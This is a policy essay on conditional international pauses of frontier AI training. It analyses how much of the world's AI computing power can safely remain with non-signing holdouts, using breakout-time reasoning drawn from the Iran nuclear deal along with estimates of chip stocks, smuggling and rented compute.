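# How much computing power outside an AI pause is safe to tolerate

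## Conditional pauses and the risk to those who sign first

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements to restrict frontier AI development, which is the training of general-purpose AI models that match or surpass the most capable ones in existence. Many of the drafters worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, and fear that nobody could control it. In these proposals, a pause is a halt to frontier training until an agreed condition for resuming is met. People could keep using existing models.

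In a conditional pause, the states that sign, called signers, pledge to stop frontier training, but the pledge takes effect only when enough other states have made it. Reaching that number is the activation condition. The arrangement works like a crowdfunding campaign, in which backers pay only if the total reaches the target. A holdout is a state, or a developer under its jurisdiction, that has not joined and continues to develop AI. The frozen frontier is the capability level of the best models on the day the pause begins, which signers agree not to exceed.

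A conditional pause lets a nervous government sign early and give up nothing until enough others join. The difficulty is deciding what counts as enough. Treaties commonly wait for a number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty*. A count of states would be a poor test for a pause, because five states without a large data centre between them could satisfy it while the biggest AI developers carried on as before. The alternative is to start the pause once signers hold a given percentage of the world's AI computing power, or "compute". That percentage is the coverage share. The rest is the outside share, and the problem is how large it can safely be.

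### Why compute serves as the yardstick

What a holdout can build depends on its chips, its people and its methods. Only the chips can be counted in a way that rival governments could check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most already regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. It takes its explanation from earlier work on compute governance, which describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

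Large groups of AI chips are detectable because they use so much electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the field's standard unit, draws about as much as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them needs as much as a fair-sized town. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt to superintelligence development, makes this comparison in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He adds that companies often advertise their large data centres. The chips are excludable, meaning that outsiders can be denied them, because few firms can make them. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main processing components for all of the chips. They are quantifiable because each chip model performs a known number of operations per second.

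People and methods are harder to measure than compute. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the research staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and notes a common belief that a few hundred of them are critical. A government could perhaps keep track of so few people, but it could not easily measure what they know. A trigger based only on compute therefore leaves out people and methods, two of the three things that determine the danger, and whoever sets the percentage has to allow for them in some other way.

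Chip counts are also uncertain. Scher is confident about finding large data centres but much less confident about finding small ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range that shows how poorly the chips' locations are known. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls limits on the chips one entity may hold suboptimal. It proposes working instead from breakout time, the time a holdout would need to reach the capability that the pause is meant to prevent. The two approaches are compatible if the tolerated percentage of computing power is derived from breakout time, which is how a defensible figure would have to be reached.

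### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer. Developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit for measuring a stock of chips. One H100 performs 990 trillion FLOP per second at the precision Scher and colleagues use in their definition, and other chips count in proportion to their speed. Sixteen H100e can therefore perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP over thirty days would need about 390 H100e at full speed, or twice as many if the chips were idle half the time.

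Developers divide their chips between several jobs. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to produce one model, such as 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments on better methods. A laboratory with 1,000 H100e that uses 400 for a training run and 600 for experiments has a research compute of 600 H100e. This division matters a lot to a holdout with few chips, because every chip it uses to train its next model is unavailable for research on how to train the one after.

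Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given capability takes less training compute. Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and co-authors, put the historical trend at a threefold reduction in compute each year. On that trend, if a model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year, an equally capable one will take 10^24 next year. Progress is uneven, and Ho and co-authors estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

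Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A run of 10^24 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP relative to last year's methods. Researchers usually express gaps in effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If efficiency triples every year, better methods alone add one order of magnitude in a little over two years.

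These definitions show why a coverage share is an awkward measure, since it is a ratio and danger depends on amounts. If the world had 1 million H100e, an outside share of 5% would be 50,000 H100e, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in under six hours at full speed. If the world's stock then grew tenfold and the outside share stayed at 5%, holdouts would have ten times as many chips. Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors must track down old chips as well as new ones for the same reason, because a small fraction of the total can still be a large number. Better methods also raise the effective compute of every chip outside the agreement.

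### Too loose a trigger, or too strict

If the signers set a low activation condition and meet it, they stop while the holdouts continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are based on a 2025 comparison of models by country and cover only the time needed to match the frozen frontier. Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

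A paused leader may stay ahead for longer than such lags imply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. Diffusion is strong while the gap is wide. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own research, so it closes the last part of the gap slowly.

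Growth in compute has the opposite effect. In Gan's model, as chips accumulate during the pause, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the others have less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement remains worth keeping for both countries through month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on one set of assumptions and are not forecasts. The mechanism seems sound, though, and it is a bigger problem for a pause with holdouts than for the case Gan models, a secret advance under an agreement, because a holdout has promised nothing and can advance openly.

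An early signer could lose its lead to a state that may be less careful, and with it most of the safety it hoped to gain. Or it might break the agreement before that happens. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a setting in which the great powers inside an agreement face only minor material constraints, and the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage their reputations. A government that sees a holdout catching up may decide to accept that damage. The pause would then collapse after the signers had given up part of their advantage.

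If the signers instead demand nearly complete coverage before the pause begins, any state whose chips exceed the permitted outside share can keep it from starting by staying out. Signing commits a government to little until then, and some might sign because they expect the pause never to begin. While everyone waits, training continues and chips spread to more places, which makes them harder to track. Scher and colleagues also warn that developers may meanwhile train a model that can substantially automate AI research. Their draft restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control the running of models too, which requires far more intrusive inspection.

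Waiting can also cancel the benefit of the stricter rule. Raising the trigger from 80% to 95% cuts the outside share from a fifth of world compute to a twentieth, a factor of four. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it quadruples in about fifteen months. If signing up the additional 15% of compute takes that long, and the better methods reach the holdouts, then a twentieth of the world's chips can train on the day the pause starts what a fifth could have trained fifteen months earlier. Growth in the number of chips cancels the benefit sooner. However, a pause with 95% coverage has fewer holdouts to watch, and signers would presumably stop publishing methods once it began. A strict trigger is therefore safer only if states can reach it fairly soon.

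### Where governments stood in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, the United States and China had announced no agreement that came close to posing this choice. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi, on the sidelines of a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and having a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

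None of this limits anyone's AI training. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues sketch a path of six stages. Secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials belong to the second stage, and negotiations over a ban on large training runs begin only in the third. By that measure, the two governments had begun some of the early work. The MIRI team wrote in November 2025 that the political will for a halt did not exist, and Bessent's remarks a year later give little sign that this had changed.

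### What the drafts say about who must join

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed of the draft agreements. Its signers would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into monitored facilities. Several deadlines, including 120 days for moving the chips, run from the day the agreement enters into force, but none of its fifteen articles is devoted to when that happens. The United States and China form the Executive Council and must agree on its decisions, and other countries join the agreement over time. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the team suggests that it take part as it does in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it observes without being a party. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the United States and China would be enough to bring in or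 hold back everyone else. It would give members access to AI infrastructure, impose chip export controls and sanctions on outsiders, and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes against a project that aims at superintelligence, whether or not its host has signed.

An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar structure but a broader council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The draft also has no article on entry into force. Its notes mention that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. They compare a single superintelligence in the hands of a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who takes that comparison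 literally will want the share of computing power outside the treaty to be close to zero. Yet the draft relies on denying chips to non-members and on enforcement against them, so it assumes that some states will stay out.

Other proposals use "conditional" in a different sense, for a pause triggered by a finding about a model. Scholefield and colleagues recommend what they call a conditional AI safety treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes audits models above a compute threshold and may order a pause if the risks are unacceptable. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a similar scheme for companies. When tests of a frontier model reveal dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other developers pause until certain safety thresholds are reached. Under either scheme, a pause could begin while much of the world's compute lay outside it. Finke expects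 wide participation to come later, with signers pressing others until every state able to host frontier development has joined.

Scholefield and colleagues list suggested thresholds for regulated training that range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds all limit the size of a single training run, but they do not set the fraction of the world's chips that must be covered before the rule takes effect.

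Figures such as 80% and 95% of world compute circulate as possible triggers for a conditional pause. It is unclear who first proposed them, and there seems to be no published derivation. They may be sensible guesses, but each rests on a judgement about how much a holdout could do with the remaining 20% or 5% of the world's chips and how long the pause has to last. A government about to give up its lead would want to see that judgement spelled out.

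## Deciding what holdouts must not reach, and for how long

A holdout with 5% of the world's AI chips could be a serious threat or a minor one, depending on what the signers want to prevent. That share is probably far too much if they want their own models to remain the most capable in the world, but it may be tolerable if they only want to be sure that nobody outside the agreement builds a superintelligence in the next two years. Nobody can calculate a safe outside share without first choosing an aim, and existing proposals suggest three.

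### Parity, deadline or response

The strictest aim is that, while the pause lasts, no holdout matches the best models that existed when it began. Signers who worry mostly about losing their lead will favour this aim, and it is easy to apply because people can test what those models can do. But matching a known capability takes less compute every year, so a long pause under this aim could tolerate almost no chips outside it.

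Keeping holdouts from reaching parity with the leader may also be the wrong goal. Gan considers a follower that starts advancing on the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader before the pause ends. The leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Its temporary lead matters only if it can use that lead to do something decisive.

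A looser aim is to keep holdouts from reaching a named dangerous capability before the pause ends, though they may catch up with the frozen frontier and even pass it. To apply this criterion, signers need an end date for the pause and the capability distance, which is the gap between the frozen frontier and the dangerous capability in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

The distance depends heavily on which capability they name. Scher and colleagues want to stop short of systems that can automate AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, distinguishes AI that fully automates coding from AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its worked example, developers working at full speed take a year and a half to get from the first to the second. The share of computing power left outside a pause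 could be small enough to keep holdouts from the second milestone but far too large to keep them from the first.

The response criterion drops the end date. Signers accept that a holdout may head for the dangerous capability at any time, as long as they would notice and act before it got there. This suits the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because nobody knows when it would end. The restrictions would stay until, among other things, researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

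### Breakout time as an inequality

The response criterion comes down to one inequality:

breakout time > detection time + response time + margin

Detection time is how long signers take to realise that the holdout is on its way to the dangerous capability. If the holdout builds openly, signers may know about its data centres from the start and still misjudge how close its researchers are to that capability. Response time lasts until the response has worked, so it includes the weeks or months that governments spend agreeing on what to do and the time that sanctions, a cut in chip supplies or a restart of the signers' own programmes need to take effect.

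The margin covers mistakes in the other terms. Breakout time is the hardest of these to estimate, and the estimate is more likely to be off by some factor than by a fixed number of months. Suppose the true breakout time could be as short as a third of the estimate, and detection and response take six months each. The true time has to exceed 12 months, so the estimate has to exceed 36, which includes a margin of 24 months.

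Gan uses a similar inequality, without a margin, for a leader that wants to restart before a follower catches up with the frozen frontier. The follower's catch-up time must exceed the shorter of the time left in the pause and the detection time plus the delay in restarting. Meeting either the deadline criterion or the response criterion is therefore enough, so signers with poor detection can still stay ahead if the pause ends soon.

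In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitors who need ten months to discover a secret advance would be quick enough on the first day, but a year later they would discover it only after the follower had overtaken. Detection time therefore still has to be shorter than catch-up time on the last day of a pause, and signers should choose the outside share accordingly.

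Signers could accept a weaker guarantee if they only wanted to deter one another. In Gan's baseline, a secret advance is unprofitable if monitors have about a one-in-three chance of discovering it in time, although a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. Holdouts have already rejected that bargain, so the inequality must actually hold against them.

### What the Iran deal measured

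Diplomats designed the July 2015 Iran nuclear deal around breakout time. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. According to senior US officials quoted in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), President Obama required a breakout time of at least one year, for ten years. They defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to accumulate enough nuclear material for one explosive. Building the weapon would take more time, so the figure included some extra margin.

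The deal turned the one-year target into physical limits. Iran kept about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz site. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, down from roughly 10,000, and had to scale back its research on better centrifuges. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at 12 months or more once Iran had taken the required steps.

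An AI pause could follow the same procedure. Chips would correspond to centrifuges, existing models to the uranium stockpile, and research on training methods to research on better centrifuges. Signers would first choose how long holdouts should need to reach the prohibited capability, then work out what combination of chips, models and research preserves that time.

### Two to three years for AI

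The September 2026 essay that proposed working from breakout time defines the danger as full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, or as the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack on people. Under its proposal, a pause should keep a skilled and well-funded team at least two to three years away from both. Signers would set the permitted capability level to fit that time, so they might have to forbid a model that is harmless in itself but too good a starting point for reaching either danger.

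The author aims for a true breakout time of at least one year to give slow institutions time to react, since many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months, which amounts to a safety factor of three. The author admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The one-year floor in particular is a guess about how governments behave, and nobody has calculated it from the steps a response would involve.

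Meeting the target would require large sacrifices. The author believes that developers are only one or two years from full recursive self-improvement, and that the best openly downloadable models are six to eight months behind the leading ones. If so, freezing AI development at today's frontier would not leave enough time, and the author leans towards destroying the weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest models. Tighter limits on chips could partly replace this step. The author suggests permitting GPT-6 with a cap of N chips per entity may give about the same breakout time as permitting the less capable Fable 5.0 with a cap of 2N.

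That exchange rate is only an illustration, but the share of chips a pause must cover depends on a rate like it, because the more advanced the starting point, the fewer chips can be tolerated outside the pause. Destroying model weights would do less against holdouts than against signers who cheat. A holdout could no longer steal or imitate the destroyed models, but it would keep its own, and everyone would keep the open ones.

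### Where AI differs from uranium

A bomb needs a roughly known quantity of material, and analysts can work out breakout time from the number and type of centrifuges. Even a deliberately crude model, such as the one in *Coming Up Short*, an essay on later US–Iran talks, is good enough to compare proposals. AI has no comparable known quantity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

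Progress in AI also speeds itself up, because AI models help researchers build the next models. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the path to a bomb, but it does not make the centrifuges spin faster. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as fast, for the same compute, as AI advances from automated coding to superhuman science. A developer at full speed would then need about 15 months for the first half of the distance and about three for the second. Signers who projected breakout time from a holdout's early progress would overestimate it badly. This is the best reason for a large margin, ahead of the general slowness of institutions.

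Iran had also agreed to let inspectors follow its uranium from the ore on and watch its centrifuge factories. A holdout has agreed to no such inspections, so signers would have to rely mostly on intelligence. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, applies the idea of breakout time to AI and expects monitoring to be difficult even when companies are under supervision. He thinks tracking the top 100 data centres or models would be much harder, and that it might be very hard to know whether a company had disabled a safety feature that slowed its research.

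The history of the Iran nuclear deal is discouraging. The United States withdrew in 2018. By 2021 Iran had deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges and could conceivably have produced a weapon's worth of material in a few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). A new agreement, reported in June 2026, followed two American-Israeli wars against Iran within a year, both launched during negotiations (TIME, 2026).

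The September proposal blames politics for the breakdown and considers the breakout design still sound. This is partly right, but the design was also weak because its limits expired. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, even with full compliance, the breakout time would have been about ten weeks in year 13 and less than three weeks by year 16. An AI pause that allowed chips and methods to accumulate outside it would have the same problem, probably sooner.

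An agreement can also fail because its wording is vague. In 2004 Iran suspended enrichment and promised Britain, France and Germany "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently. Iran disagreed, and the deal collapsed the following year (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Signers of an AI pause would risk the same dispute if they ruled out "dangerous capabilities" without a test for them.

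### Six months, two years or several decades

Under the deadline criterion, the length of the pause matters as much as the number of chips. If a holdout has already reached the frozen frontier, keeps a constant stock of chips and improves its methods at the historical rate of threefold a year, it would reach a dangerous capability two orders of magnitude away in a little over four years.

| Length of pause | Gain in effective compute from better methods | Does the holdout cross two orders of magnitude? |
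|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | No |
| 1 to 2 years | 3- to 9-fold | No |
| 5 years | about 240-fold | Yes |
| 10 years | about 59,000-fold | Yes |

A small holdout working alone would probably improve its methods more slowly than the whole field has. But the calculation leaves out any new chips and any help from AI in research.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over so short a period, even the parity criterion might hold against most holdouts. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an "extra year or two". A holdout close to the frontier could catch up in that time, so the parity criterion would probably fail unless holdouts had very few chips. The deadline criterion could still be met if they had a fair number.

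Gan estimates the risk of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, and at 27%, 7% and 2.3% after mutual pauses of one, two and three years. These figures assume that the first country to finish development ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%. The benefit of a long pause therefore depends on what the slower country does afterwards, and a holdout is the country least likely to have promised anything about that.

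Finke recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension. Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan examines, also has a five-year pause, but it freezes development at the level of top human experts. That leaves a much shorter capability distance than a freeze at today's level, so the same five years would require a smaller outside share. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially without being enough, and they prepare for decades. Extending the threefold trend over thirty years gives implausible numbers, but the direction is clear enough. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, so their draft restricts research as well as training. Holdouts would be outside that restriction too. A pause of several decades therefore cannot rest on a deadline calculation unless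 the outside share is practically zero, and signers would have to rely on responding to holdouts.

### The smallest run that signers could catch

Signers can respond only to what they find, and a dangerous run may come to need so little compute that they can no longer detect it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of supervised chips, bringing new chips under supervision, and finding hidden chips. Smaller runs do not make the first task much harder, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. The second is easier because few companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips fails first, because small facilities are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

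Koopmanschap and Barten judge that signers could detect most sites down to roughly 10,000 H100e if nobody tried to hide them, and that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. This figure rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that signers could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

Four of the eight proposals reviewed limit the size of training runs, with maximums between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. At full speed, 10,000 H100e can perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day but would need more than three years for 10^27. The lowest limit is therefore hard to enforce by searching for sites, while the highest is much easier.

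Hidden chips become harder to police as dangerous runs need less computing power. If a dangerous run needed 100,000 H100e on the day the pause began and the requirement fell threefold a year, it would need 10,000 after about two years. A longer pause would need better detection or some way of slowing research outside it. Some chips will also be missing from every count, so a treaty that claims 99% coverage has to include those, along with the chips holdouts openly own, when judging whether the total is below the breaking point.

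### The right to resume

Signers may also respond by restarting their own development. Finke recommends letting any signer withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He bases the period on a scenario in which a holdout that was far behind obtains enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signer that gave notice immediately would be free to act when the site was ready. Finke would leave the clause out if no holdout could develop frontier AI. Even without the clause, a signer might have a legal way out, because Finke thinks a holdout with a realistic chance of passing the signers could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

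A right to resume loosens the requirement, since signers who only want to stay ahead need to restart in time rather than stop the holdout. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months if the leader can restart at once. A one-month delay cuts this to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay to 10.9. With Finke's four-month delay, cooperation would end before month six by the same calculation.

After the legal restriction ends, laboratories still have to regain their pace. Researchers have debated how fast they could do so, using the term "overhang". *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts post from the GPT-4 period, defines overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were free to. The post contrasts two simple models. In one, a laboratory jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old rate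 from where it stopped, so a two-year pause shortens its lead by two years.

The truth probably lies between them. There are reasons to doubt a full jump: laboratories learn from each large training run how to do the next, and they would also miss the revenue, staff and AI research tools that uninterrupted progress brings. But some potential for a jump would still build up. The AI Futures Project describes a pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. It expects that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run and that companies might generate training data ahead of time. The chips that serve customers during the pause would also be available for training afterwards.

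Overhang makes a larger outside share tolerable, because signers could recover quickly if a holdout came close. It also makes the end of the pause more dangerous, because signers would rush through the riskiest levels of capability. AI Impacts suggests raising a compute ceiling gradually instead of lifting it on a fixed date. That would suit a pause that ends because the safety work has succeeded, but in an emergency it would take up time signers need to respond.

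Removing chips altogether has a similar drawback. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. But if holdouts kept their chips, only the signers would face that delay.

The right to resume helps signers who fear losing their lead, but it does not stop a holdout from building something nobody can control, and a restarted race adds to that danger. Gan finds that if governments accept the scenario's estimate of an 80% risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting, even after discovering a secret advance. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. Governments that think superintelligence is likely to be fatal whoever builds it cannot count resumption as a response.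 For them, the response time in the inequality is the time needed to stop the holdout, so the tolerable outside share is smaller.

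## Counting the chips holdouts have and what they could train

To judge what a holdout could build, signers need to know how many chips it has, how that number will change during the pause, and how large a training run the chips could complete. The arithmetic is easy, but counting the chips is harder, and the error in the count is sometimes larger than the gap between a 95% trigger and a 99% trigger.

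### The world's stock

No authority keeps a register of AI chips, so researchers usually start from *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI infers deliveries for five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) from revenue, prices, company statements and press reports. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a later total from the same data of about 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025.

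Most of the database's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Some delivered chips are not yet running, and Epoch AI does not subtract those that have failed. It also leaves out smaller designers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese makers other than Huawei, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, account for about 200,000 H100e. That is 1% of 20 million, which is the entire share that a 99% trigger would leave outside the pause.

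By autumn 2026 the 20 million figure was badly out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole industry sold in the previous four years. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 1 million more in the second quarter and 2 million in the third, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Adding these to the 20 million gives a stock of at least 46 million by the end of the year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and a stock growing at that rate would reach 50 million. That makes 50 million a reasonable projection for the end of 2026, though the 20 million figure is better documented. A 5% share outside the pause would be 1 million H100e of the earlier stock and 2.5 million of the projected one.

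### Chips inside China

China has the largest stock of chips after the United States. It may well sign, but researchers have studied its chips closely, and their work shows what counting a holdout's chips would involve. ChinaTalk adds up four sources of supply as of about the end of 2025.

| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
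| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk also published an independent estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much compute China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He too arrived at about 2.8 million, but says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

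Other counts are lower because they cover less. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. This is close to what Epoch AI's figures imply for legal purchases and domestic production, so it probably omits smuggled and rented chips. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave a national total of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second. If the speaker meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100e. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its charts as lower bounds, since outsiders can verify only some of the systems.

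Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

China's own chip production matters most for a long pause, because signers cannot withhold those chips. The main obstacle to that production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Only about 240,000 of them would contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory and suit one stage of running a finished model, and 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out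 in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

Those chips are also less useful for training than Nvidia chips with the same H100e count, because Huawei's software is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Signers who counted every H100e alike would overestimate what a holdout relying on Huawei could train, at least until Huawei's software improved.

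### Smuggled chips

The most detailed study of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first starts with chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations up to the end of 2025 describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for most of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had bought from Nvidia, a shortfall of about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100e.

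The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one handles, which could be anywhere from a couple of hundred to 12,000 a year. After adjusting for buyers who don't use dealers, this gives about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

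The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But we can't tell from this gap how many chips came by other routes.

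The range is 1.5% to 8% of a world stock of 20 million. If China were a holdout, smuggled chips alone could make signers wrong to believe they had 95% of the world's compute. If China signed, the same chips would make the agreement harder to enforce, because the government could order their owners to declare them but would have no list to check the declarations against.

### Rented chips

A developer can also train on chips in another country without owning them. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes one such deal, between ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, which the Wall Street Journal first reported. The Carnegie Endowment describes another, in which Tencent pays a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. One B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the two deals cover about 90,000 and 37,500 H100e. Many Chinese customers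 in South-East Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, and Carnegie notes that US law permitted such deals.

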